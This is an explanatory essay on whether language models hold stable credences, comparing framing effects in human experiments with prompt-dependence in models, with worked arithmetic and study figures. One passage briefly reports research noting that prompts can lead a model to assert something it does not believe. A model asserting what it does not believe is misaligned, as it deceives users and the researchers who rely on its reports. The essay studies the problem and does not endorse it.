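# Context Effects in People and in Language Models: Does Memory Change What They Show About Credence?

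## What people and language models carry from one question to the next

People often answer the same question differently when its wording changes or when other questions come before it. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied such shifts for decades, and machine learning researchers now find similar shifts in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both cases, an answer that depends on phrasing may not express a settled degree of confidence.

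A person comes to a question with memories and a body, while a model has a set of numbers fixed in training and whatever text it has received in the current conversation. This difference could make shifting answers either weaker or stronger evidence against a model's having degrees of confidence than against a person's, and it is not obvious which.

Suppose a researcher asks a person "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and, ten minutes later, "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The person remembers the first question and their answer to it. They may wonder why the researcher is asking again, and they may want to avoid contradicting themselves. If a language model gets both questions in one conversation, the first question and the model's answer are part of the text it processes to answer the second. If the second question comes in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no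 text from earlier ones, the model has only its training and the new text. Keeling and Street (2024) use this pair of wordings as an example in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, and point out that models assign different probabilities to their answers under equivalent wordings.

### Credence, context effects and evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is nearly sure of it, and someone with a credence of 0.5 is undecided.

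Philosophers disagree about what such a number describes. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real psychological state which, together with what the person values, causes behaviour. Behaviourists treat it as something a theorist derives from choices. If an agent's preferences are consistent enough, the theorist can represent the agent as weighing outcomes by how likely and how valuable they are. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean credences in the mentalist sense, since they mostly cite reported confidence and repeated answers as evidence, not patterns of choice.

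A context effect is any change in an answer caused by what surrounds the question, such as its wording, the order of questions or earlier text. A framing effect is a context effect caused by describing the same facts or options in different ways. Prompt-dependence is the usual term for variation in a model's answer or stated confidence when its prompt, the text given to it, changes.

Many context effects are harmless. If a friend remarks, between the two times a person is asked, that Fincher only produced the film, the person's confidence that he directed it should fall. Write cr(P) for the person's credence in a proposition P, and cr(P | E) for their credence in P given evidence E. Someone who moves from cr(P) = 0.95 to cr(P | E) = 0.7 is responding as someone with credences should. A change of answer counts against a credence only if the change of context carried no relevant evidence, so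 that cr(P | E) equals cr(P) but the answer changes anyway.

Contexts that pass this test are hard to find. A listener may take the question "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" as a sign that somebody doubts it, and becoming slightly less sure may be a sensible response. The problem is worse with models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that when a prompt gets a model to contradict what it says elsewhere, researchers often cannot tell whether the prompt changed the model's belief or led it to assert something it does not believe. Models also readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and an answer given in a role is little evidence of how confident the model is.

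Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief that a researcher extracts from a model. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same state of affairs and should get the same credence. They treat this as a matter of degree, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, only coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. So a single reversal settles nothing about a person or a model, since the size of the shift and the number of questions that show it both matter.

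### What a person carries

When a researcher asks a person a second question, the person may remember the first question, their answer and the look on the researcher's face. This is episodic memory, which is memory of particular events. The person also has general knowledge, much of which they don't remember learning. For example, many people know who directed a famous film but could not say when they found out.

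People also carry their mood and bodily state from one question to the next. These change even when nobody speaks, so a researcher who asks an identically worded question twice never finds the person in quite the same state. People carry commitments too, because they have told friends things, placed bets and made plans, and others hold them to what they said.

Researchers call any influence of an earlier question or answer on a later answer by the same respondent carry-over. A wish to be consistent, for example, can push the second answer towards the first, while a suspicion that the researcher wants a different answer can push it away.

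A person also keeps thinking between questions. The early 2024 chatbots that Shanahan and Singler (2024) describe in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* did no computation between turns, kept each conversation separate from every other, and did not learn from users in real time. Training on past conversations could change a later version of the model, but that took weeks or months. Shanahan and Singler add that newer releases avoid some of these limits. Some products, for instance, now save notes from old conversations and insert them into new ones as text.

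### How a model gets from text to an answer

Besides chance, three things affect a model's answer. The weights are numbers that are fixed by training and shared by every conversation with the model. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next word. The attention cache stores intermediate results for earlier text, for use in later steps of the same conversation. An instance is a model together with the particular text in one context window.

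The context usually holds more than the user's words. OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching lists a hidden system message, definitions of the tools the model may use, the application developer's instructions, and the conversation so far. Two users who type the same question into different products therefore put it in different contexts.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain how these parts work together. In outline:

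1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and other layers combine and enrich the information at the token itself. The weights determine what every layer does.
3. At each attention layer the model computes two further vectors for the token. The key works like an index entry for the kind of information on offer, and the value holds the information. Both go into the cache. When a later token comes through, the model compares a query vector for that token with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.
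4. From the final vector of the last token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.
5. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

The conversion in step 4 depends on a setting called temperature, which the user or developer chooses. If xₖ is the score of token k and T is the temperature, the probability of token k is

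pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose for simplicity that only "Yes" and "No" are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probability of "Yes" is about 0.88. At T = 2 it drops to 0.73, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The weights and the text are the same in all three cases.

Once the temperature is set, the output probabilities depend only on the weights W and the context c. The model computes the cache from W and c, so the cache is not a third input, but it can hold a great deal that a reader of the conversation would not see. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

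In one case, Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found that a representation of the word "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The plan did not appear in the text, but the text and the model's weights were enough to produce it, so running the same model on the same text would produce it again.

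According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for the coding tool Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests, so the tool resends the whole conversation each time. A cache saves the company from processing the earlier part again. It expires after five minutes or an hour of inactivity, depending on the setting, and the next request then recomputes everything. That reply is slower and more expensive, but the conversation continues where it left off. Beckmann and Butlin note that the rebuilt cache is extremely similar to the original, with only tiny differences from rounding. If a different model takes over the conversation, it can't use the old cache and has to build its own, which may hold a different plan for the rhyme.

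Chance enters at step 5. OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce different outputs, with or without caching. A random draw can also affect later output, but only through the token it picks, which becomes part of the context for every token that follows.

Between two questions, the context is nearly all that varies for a language model, but it is not the model's whole state. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. That state is far from blank, because it includes the weights, which hold most of what the model knows and do not change from one question to the next. For example, given the words "Michael Jordan plays" in a fresh context, a model can supply "basketball" because the weights hold the association.

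A standing state exists before anyone asks a question and outlasts the answer. If a model has standing credences, the weights are the natural place for them, as Keeling and Street presume. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's credence as a probability over ways the world might be, and stresses that researchers cannot read it off the weights and have to infer it from what the model generates.

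### Measuring a model's confidence

Researchers have three main ways of making that inference, and Keeling and Street have doubts about each.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask for a number. If a model replies "75%" to "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. But the reply is drawn at random, and another draw might have given 60% or 90%. Keeling and Street concede that people are similar, in that a credence may dispose someone to report figures near it without guaranteeing any particular one. Unlike people, models are trained to imitate the way people talk, including how they express confidence, so a stated number might reflect only that imitation. The wording of the request also varies. Some versions ask for a figure between 0 and 1, others for a figure between 0 and 10. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026)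 compares the confidence that models state across such variants and finds that it varies less in larger models.

A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and use the frequency of each answer to estimate the model's credence in it. If 95 of 100 independent replies name David Fincher, the estimate for Fincher is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.4. Repetition averages out the chance variation between replies, but the frequencies still depend on the temperature and the sampling rule. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, and a strict enough rule will make almost any model look consistent. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training (normally 1) and sampling from the full distribution. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

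The last method reads the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Yes" or "True" instead of drawing answers. This removes chance, but it measures the probability of a word rather than a credence in a proposition. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, so the researcher should add their probabilities. Some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the researcher should then divide by the total for all words that affirm or deny. This still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. If a model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious rule for combining the two figures into one credence. And when two equivalent wordings give different probabilities, the choice of which to report is arbitrary.

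Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible that models have credences, that the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the figures in the literature may be generally wrong. A shift between two wordings of a prompt may therefore show that the model has no stable credence, or that the instrument is bad. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a probe, a small separate program trained to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. One probe was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France." They attributed the drop to the probe rather than to the model's knowledge of geography.

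### Two opposed arguments

The difference between people and models supports two arguments about what prompt-dependence shows. According to the first, prompt-dependence is weaker evidence against a model having credences than framing effects are against a person having them.

- L1. A model's weights do not change between questions, so the prompt is most of what can vary in the model's state.
- L2. When a person meets a second wording, most of what they carry stays in place, including their memories and commitments.
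- L3. Changing a model's prompt therefore resembles asking a differently situated subject, while rewording a question for a person means asking the same subject again.
- L4. Different answers from differently situated subjects are only weak evidence that either subject lacks a credence.
- L5. So prompt-dependence counts less heavily against a model's having credences than framing effects count against a person's.

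If two witnesses give different answers because one of them has read the newspaper, nobody would infer that neither has a view, which illustrates L4. The step from L1 to L3 is the most open to challenge. Replacing "Did" with "Is it true that" changes a few words in a context that may contain thousands, and it changes none of the model's weights. A defender of the argument has to explain why such a small change creates a different situation. Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's credences would belong to the weights, the instance or something else, and L3 is easier to accept on some of these views than on others.

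The second argument runs the other way and makes prompt-dependence more damaging.

- M1. A credence must be a standing state.
- M2. A person whose answers shift with the wording still has memory and conduct that can anchor such a state.
- M3. A model whose answers shift with the prompt has nothing else to anchor one.
- M4. So prompt-dependence counts more heavily against a model's having credences than framing effects count against a person's.

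Ordinary usage supports M1. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it while asleep or thinking about lunch. M1 also has a long history in philosophy. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the theory of credence, defined a belief by its role in guiding behaviour, and most commentators take him to mean that believing something is being disposed to act in certain ways. Morelli (2025), in *Habits and dispositions*, objects that Ramsey spoke of habits, and that habits are not the same as dispositions. The difference matters little for M1, since both outlast a single answer.

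How steady the state has to be is a separate question. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, build a score from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a belief must stay sufficiently probable given anything else the believer does not reject. For a proposition P that a model believes, they take every other proposition x that the model does not disbelieve, estimate the probability of P given x, and report the share of cases in which that probability stays above a threshold for belief. A model may strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" without having ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes its belief about Norway more fragile than it looks.

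Across 12 models, the typical average score was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. When a user kept challenging a model, its lower-scoring beliefs moved more, on average, than higher-scoring beliefs it had held with similar probability. This was true in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. These scores are evidence against the idea that everything in a model is equally sensitive to context. But they measure whether a belief stays above a threshold, and a credence could fall from 0.95 to 0.7 without crossing it. If M1 requires the credence itself to stay steady, it requires more than Dies and colleagues tested.

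Smith and colleagues give M3 its most direct support. They judge that models' beliefs are unstable and depend far more on context than those of people or animals. They base this on case studies of models and do not measure people for comparison. They also explain why a model's behaviour reveals so little about its beliefs. When a person says one thing and does another, the action often shows which they believe, but a model in an ordinary chat only produces more text. Observers can guess that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from what it does, but nobody is sure what a model wants, if anything. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point about bets. Researchers can give people a reason to report their real credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot collect the money.

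Critics of M3 reply that models that write and run code, or otherwise act through software, do have conduct of a kind, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the weights also persist. The two sides disagree about whether the weights anchor a credence or only a large repertoire of possible answers.

Each premise is tested in at least one of eight cases, except M1, which is mainly a claim about what a credence is.

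| Case | Premise under test | Result that would tell against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer one problem in two wordings | L2 | The effect appears only when different people see each wording |
| The same rewordings given to people and to models | L3 | Models shift about as much as people do |
| People with impaired memory | M2 | Attitudes last in people who cannot recall what formed them |
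| A model that can or cannot see its first answer | M3 | The answers agree even when the first is out of sight |
| A model asked to keep a number in mind | L1 | The model holds one particular number that the text does not determine |
| Long conversations that change a model's answers | L4 | Answers drift after text that has no bearing on the question |
| Many questions that bear on a single degree of belief | M3 | One credence predicts the answers to all of them |
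| One model in many conversations | L3 | The credence belongs to the model that the conversations share |

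## One problem in two wordings: what studies of people can and cannot show

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem about a disease, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. The United States is preparing for an outbreak that experts expect to kill 600 people, and readers have to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One version describes the programmes by the lives they save:

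- Program A saves 200 people.
- Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

The other version describes them by the deaths:

- Under Program A, 400 people die.
- Under Program B, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two versions offer the same choice. Yet most people who read about lives saved pick the safe programme, and most who read about deaths pick the gamble. The usual explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Saving 200 people is a gain compared with everyone dying, and people tend to play safe with gains. When the reference point is everyone living, 400 deaths are a loss, and people will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

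LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, repeated the experiment with 234 students at Princeton, each of whom saw one version. Of those who read about lives saved, 28% chose the gamble, compared with 68% of those who read about deaths. To test whether careful thought protects people from the effect, the researchers asked half of the students to justify their choices and used a questionnaire to measure how much each student enjoys thinking. Neither made a reliable difference to the effect across seven framing problems.

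The disease problem is better evidence about preferences than about credences, because it tells everyone what the probabilities are. Write u(n) for the value that a person places on n survivors. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability and prefers the safe programme must have

u(200) > ⅓ u(600) + ⅔ u(0),

and someone who prefers the gamble must have the opposite. No single set of values fits a person who prefers the safe programme in one version and the gamble in the other. This is awkward for behaviourists, who derive credences from consistent choices. A mentalist can reply that the person's credence in the gamble's success stayed at one third throughout, and that only their feelings about the outcomes changed.

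A more basic limit is that each student saw only one version, so nobody in the experiment changed their answer. Because the versions were assigned at random, the 40-point gap is good evidence that the wording affected some of the students, but it does not show which ones or how many.

LeBoeuf and Shafir came closer to measuring individuals by scoring each student by the share of their answers that went the way the wording was supposed to push them. A student who ignored the wording would score 0.5 on average, and the actual average was 0.63. We would expect that average if 26% of the students always followed the wording and the rest ignored it, or if every student followed it 26% of the time. No student answered more than seven problems, which is too few to tell whether a particular student followed the wording always, sometimes or never.

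### When the same people see both wordings

The obvious remedy is to give both versions to the same people, which psychologists call a within-subjects design. In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between. They renamed the programmes to make the repetition harder to spot.

28% of the students chose differently the second time. Three quarters of these switched in the expected direction, so about 21% of the students chose the safe option when the wording was about lives and the gamble when it was about deaths, while 7% did the reverse. So framing effects occur within one person whose memories and commitments are largely unchanged. This supports L2, the premise that most of what a person carries stays in place when they meet a second wording. If the effect had appeared only between different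 people, L2 would have been doubtful.

But the effect was much smaller than the one between groups. In their first answers, 25% of the students who read about lives saved chose the gamble, against 57% of those who read about deaths, a gap of 32 points. Over both answers, the gap was only 21 − 7 = 14 points. Since half of the students saw each version first, the overall gap is the average of the gap among first answers and the gap among second answers. The gap among second answers must therefore have been about −4 points, so the wording of the second version had almost no net effect.

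A second problem shows the same pattern. Students voted for one of two political candidates. The candidates' policies were the same in both versions, but the versions differed in which candidate represented the status quo. The gap was 16 points among first answers and about 5 points overall, which again implies no gap in that direction among second answers. The natural explanation is carry-over, in which the memory of the first answer counteracted the effect of the new wording.

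The questionnaire on thinking supports the same conclusion. Of the students who most enjoyed thinking, 79% gave the same answer to both versions of the disease problem, compared with 65% of the others. Yet the wording had affected the first answers of both groups equally. LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that thoughtful people are better than others at staying consistent, but that framing affects them just as much.

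Moral philosophers have argued about these designs because moral philosophy often tests theories against people's judgements about particular cases, and a judgement that depends on irrelevant wording looks like poor evidence. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral framing, with 49,564 participants, and found an average difference between groups of half a standard deviation. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the difference fell to 0.22 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the higher average would then give a higher answer than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if framing had no effect.

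In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that experiments of this kind cannot show how far moral framing extends, because no participant sees both versions. They gave the same participants both versions for four types of moral framing effect, and conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Reliability here concerns whether a judgement is likely to be correct. People can hold settled views that are unreliable, so the conclusion doesn't imply that they have no settled views.

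People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one person could be sacrificed to save five, then asked again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% reversed, moving from one side of the scale to the other. More than half of the participants reversed their rating of at least one dilemma. Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. Most participants did not report changing their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas, and those who did accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People whose ratings had changed by the second week were also more likely to change them again by the third.

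A within-subjects study therefore needs a baseline for switches that the wording did not cause. In the disease problem, the 7% who switched in the unexpected direction provide a rough baseline. If random switches are equally common in both directions, another 7% of the students switched in the expected direction by chance. That would leave about 14% who switched because of the wording, half of all those who switched.

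### How much people remember of an earlier answer

If carry-over shrank the effect, people must remember their answers for most of an hour. Survey researchers have tested whether they do, because they often ask a question twice and want to treat the two answers as independent.

In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) asked 115 students to rate from 0 to 10 how easy or difficult they found it to deal with important problems in their lives. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they asked the students if they remembered their answer, then asked them to reproduce it or make their best guess. Overall, 60% gave exactly the same number.

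Memory does not explain all of that, because a student can also give the same number by luck or by working it out afresh from an unchanged opinion. Schwarz and colleagues estimate the contribution of memory by subtraction. Of the students who said they remembered their answer, 66% reproduced it, against 49% of those who said they did not. If luck and stable opinions explain the 49%, and produce matches equally often in both groups, memory explains the remaining 17 points. Two thirds of the students said they remembered, so memory explains the repeated answers of about 11 in every 100 students.

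Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, did the same with 1,858 members of a German survey panel, again after about 20 minutes. The difference between those who did and did not claim to remember was 20 points (64% against 44%). Their belief questions are especially relevant because they come close to asking for a credence. In one, respondents said how likely it was that they could help prevent climate change by using less power. People reproduced their answers about beliefs less often (53%) than their answers about attitudes (64%) or behaviour (65%), and for beliefs the difference between the two groups was only 10 points.

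The subtraction can go wrong in either direction. Schwarz and colleagues point out that some respondents may deny remembering to avoid another question, which would make memory look weaker than it is. People with strong opinions may both remember their answers better and change them less, so some of the apparent effect of memory may come from firmness of opinion. In the German study, those who had chosen an endpoint of the scale claimed to remember in 96% of cases and were right in 85%.

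These studies also measure whether people can recall an answer, not whether they use it when they answer again. A choice between two programmes is probably easier to remember than a point on an 11-point scale. So the figures make it plausible that carry-over affected answers to the disease problem, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from them.

Researchers have not found a good way to remove the memory. Schwarz and colleagues tried to interfere with it by having half of their students spend one minute judging the grammar of sentences made from fragments of the original question. The task didn't help, and 75% of these students said they remembered their answer, compared with 58% of the others.

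After an hour, people's memory of their first answer still gets in the way, and waiting longer does help. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked 3,809 people to reproduce their answers after four months, and only 29% of the answers matched. The share was 34% where people claimed to remember and 27% where they did not, so some memory seems to have remained. But someone who answers a reworded question differently after four months may have changed their mind.

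### Why a 30-point effect can mean anything from 30 to 90 switches

Researchers cannot ask the same person both versions from the same starting point, so they usually measure the average effect instead. We can infer little about individuals from an average, as a small example shows.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 people would choose the safe option under frame A, and 40 would choose it under frame B. The average effect is 30 percentage points. How many of the 100 would answer differently under the two frames?

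Let x be the number who would choose the safe option under both. Then 70 − x would choose it only under A, and 40 − x only under B. The number who would switch is

(70 − x) + (40 − x) = 110 − 2x.

The value of x can be at most 40, because only 40 people choose the safe option under B. It must be at least 10, because groups of 70 and 40 among 100 people must overlap by at least 10. The number of switches is 30 if x is 40, and 90 if x is 10.

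| What people would choose | Fewest switches | Choices under A and B unrelated | Most switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under both frames | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Safe under A, risky under B | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Risky under A, safe under B | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Risky under both frames | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| **Total who switch** | **30** | **54** | **90** |

All three columns produce the same result in an experiment that shows each person one frame. In the first column, 70 people would choose the same option under either wording. In the last, only 10 would, and 30 people would switch in the direction opposite to the average. More generally, if a share p chooses the safe option under one frame and a share q under the other, the share who would switch lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For the 234 Princeton students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study, that share could be anywhere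 from 40% to 96%.

The lower limit also suggests that their second study missed some switches. The 32-point gap among first answers means that at least 32% of the students would have chosen the safe option if they had first read about lives saved, and the gamble if they had first read about deaths. When the students answered both versions, only 21% showed that pattern. With 292 students, the 32-point gap could be off by about 11 points either way, so some of the shortfall may be chance, but carry-over would also produce a shortfall.

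The example assumes that each person has a definite answer to each frame, but the week-to-week reversals in moral judgements make that doubtful. Suppose instead that all 100 people are alike, and that each has a 70% chance of choosing the safe option under A and a 40% chance under B. On average, the results would then match the middle column, with 54 people giving different answers under A and B, even though the wording affects everyone to the same moderate degree.

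### Asking a model both versions from the same starting point

A researcher can give a language model frame A in one fresh context and frame B in another, with any saved notes switched off, so that nothing carries over between them. This is impossible with a person. The researcher then sees the model's answer to both versions of every problem. Suppose a model chooses the safe option in 70 of 100 problems under A and in 40 under B. Those totals allow for anywhere from 30 to 90 switches, and the researcher can count how many there were.

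The researcher can also measure how much a model's replies vary by chance. Suppose that on one problem a model has a 0.7 probability of choosing the safe option under A and 0.4 under B. One reply to A and one to B will differ 54% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. But two replies to the same version will also differ, 42% of the time under A and 48% under B, so most of the 54% would occur without any rewording. With a person, a researcher gets at best one reply to each version, and the first affects the second.

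It is unfair to compare a model's full record of switches with a human average. If a model changes its answer on 54% of problems when the wording changes, and the same change moves people by only 30 points, the model sounds almost twice as unstable. But 100 people who behaved like the model would also produce an average effect of 30 points, and nobody would see their 54 switches. Researchers should compare averages with averages, as studies that give the same rewordings to people and models can do, or compare the model's switches with the full range of switching that the human data allow.

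A full record of a model's answers is better evidence, and fair to use, when the question is about the model alone. If a model reverses its answer on 90 problems out of 100, far more often than it would if the wording stayed the same, it has a problem whether or not people do the same. But when we compare models with people, it is a mistake to assume that people are stable because nobody can observe their switches. Models may seem more changeable than people partly because their switches are easier to see.

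### When both wordings are in view

A defender of people can reply that when people notice they have answered two versions of one question differently, they often correct the inconsistency. This suggests that they have a view which the wording only disturbed.

The best evidence for the reply comes from *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a study of how people deal with inconsistencies in their moral judgements. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. The researchers then let them judge the cases again. The group that again saw the cases separately fully resolved 38% of its inconsistencies, while the group that saw each pair together on one screen fully resolved 52%.

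Some inconsistencies would disappear by chance in any second round, while new ones appeared elsewhere, so the researchers also added up the differences over all five pairs, including those that started out consistent. The total fell from 5.1 to 3.7 in the group that saw the cases separately, and from 5.1 to 3.0 in the group that saw them together. Chance alone would have left the total about the same. People therefore seem to become more consistent, and more so when the conflict is easy to see.

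The reply has limits, because almost half of the inconsistencies persisted at least in part when both cases were on the screen. A third group, which also saw its own earlier ratings and had to say whether they were consistent, did not do clearly better than the second. Some people openly recognised an inconsistency but did not remove it, and others removed one without having recognised it.

It is also unclear whether people who reconcile two answers are returning to an opinion they held all along or sticking to whatever they said first. Researchers can test this by varying the order of the two versions. If people settle on the same answer whichever version they saw first, there is some reason to think they already held that opinion.

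LeBoeuf and Shafir's figures suggest that many people stick to their first answer. Assuming that students switched at the same rates in both orders, 18% (25% − 7%) of those who first read about lives saved chose the gamble both times, compared with 36% (57% − 21%) of those who first read about deaths. The answer that consistent students gave therefore depended heavily on which version they read first. This weakens the support that reconciliation gives to M2, the premise that a person's memory and conduct can anchor a standing credence, because the memory that kept answers consistent seems in many cases to have preserved an effect of the wording.

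For a model, the matching test is to put both frames in one context. Each human design has its own counterpart.

| Study of people | Matching test for a model |
|---|---|
| Different people see each wording | Each wording in a fresh context, with only the averages compared |
| The same people see both, an hour apart | One wording, the model's answer, unrelated text and then the other wording, all in one context |
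| People see both on one screen | Both wordings in a single prompt |

The match in the second row is imperfect. After 20 minutes, about four in ten survey respondents could not reproduce their earlier answer, while a model's earlier answer is still in its context word for word. The model could be consistent just by copying that answer, so a researcher has to hide it to rule this out. The order of the frames also matters, because a model that always agrees with its first answer, whichever frame produced it, behaves like the students who stuck to their first choice.

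A model that gives conflicting answers in two fresh contexts has had no chance to detect the conflict. Many people reconcile their answers when shown both wordings, and if the model does the same when it is given both, its earlier switches should count against it no more than theirs count against them. Continuing to contradict itself with both wordings in the same context counts more heavily against it, though plenty of people do this too.

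### When a choice of words is evidence

The argument so far rests on the assumption that switching is a mistake. A different defence, which could apply to both people and models, is that two descriptions of the same facts can give a listener different information, because speakers choose their words for reasons. For example, a doctor who recommends an operation is more likely to say that 80% of patients survive it than that 20% die.

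Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.5 that an operation is a good idea. They think that a doctor would mention survival 80% of the time if it were a good idea and 40% of the time if it were not. When the doctor mentions survival, the listener's credence should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

If the doctor mentions deaths instead, the same calculation with 0.2 and 0.6 gives 0.25. The statistics are the same in both cases, but a listener who reaches these different credences has still reasoned correctly, because the wording is part of the evidence E, as in the harmless context effects described earlier.

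The disease problem may contain information of this kind. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. If readers take the numbers as minimums, the safe programme is better in the first version, and it makes sense to choose it only there. The descriptions of the gamble cover everyone, so they leave no such gap. But readers are told to assume that the estimates are exact, which makes the "at least" reading harder to justify. LeBoeuf and Shafir also admit that some of their other problems change more than the description. In the one about the two candidates, the status quo differs between versions, although they regard this change as fairly unimportant.

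If the defence is right, someone who has heard both descriptions from the same source can no longer learn anything from the choice between them, so their answers should agree. People are less inconsistent when they see two cases together, which fits this prediction but also fits the simpler idea that people dislike contradicting themselves. The inconsistencies that remain are harder for the defence to explain, although some of them will be random variation.

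The same point applies to models for much the same reason. They learn from text whose writers chose their words, so the choice between "saved" and "die" will often correlate with other facts about the situation. A model that responds to such a cue may be using evidence as a sensible reader would. A researcher could test this by telling people and models that a coin toss decided the wording. The choice of words would then carry no information, and any remaining shift would need another explanation.

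## The same changes of wording given to people and to models

To compare averages for people with averages for models, researchers have to give both the same rewordings. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) did this with instructions for labelling text. Researchers usually call a model "brittle" when a minor change in the prompt changes its answers.

Five open models, whose weights anyone can download, labelled short texts in four tasks: rating offensiveness, rating politeness, detecting irony and identifying emotions. The offensiveness instruction began "How would you rate the offensiveness of the following text" and offered five labels, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Li and colleagues then changed the instruction in about 40 ways. They expected people to ignore some changes, such as synonyms, typing errors, capital letters and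 a new order for the labels, but expected others to matter, such as different labels, added definitions or a request for a confidence score. Each model answered every version 100 times for each text.

People cost more to test than models, so the human part covered only the offensiveness and emotion tasks. Each task had the original instruction and nine changed versions, and ten people answered each version for each text. Nobody saw more than one version of a task, so this was a between-subjects experiment.

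### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The researchers compared the answers to each changed version with the answers to the original, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let pₖ be the share of answers that chose label k under the original wording, qₖ the share under the new wording, and mₖ the average of the two. The distance is

D = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ).

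D is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same proportions and 1 if they have no label in common. Suppose there are only two labels and 90% of answers to the original wording are "offensive". D is about 0.09 if the new wording reduces that share to 60%, and about 0.53 if it reduces it to 10%. Software packages differ in the logarithm they use, and some report the square root of D, so the study's figures are most useful when we compare them with one another.

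Here are some of the results. The figures for models are averages over the five.

| Task | Change to the instruction | Models | People | Did people shift more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | "or" becomes "and" in the list of labels | 0.06 | 0.31 | No |
| Offensiveness | Misspelled labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | No |
| Offensiveness | Labels in reverse order | 0.27 | 0.32 | Yes |
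| Offensiveness | A scale from 1 to 7 replaces the five labels | 0.47 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Emotion | Misspelled labels | 0.25 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Emotion | Labels in shuffled order | 0.21 | 0.29 | No |
| Emotion | Other labels, meant to be equivalent | 0.42 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Emotion | A request to be careful | 0.07 | 0.34 | Yes |

Over all the changes that both groups received, the average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. People probably aren't more brittle than models, despite their higher average. Changing "or" to "and" (first row) produced a distance of 0.31 in people, almost as much as reversing the labels, but it is hard to believe that it changed many opinions.

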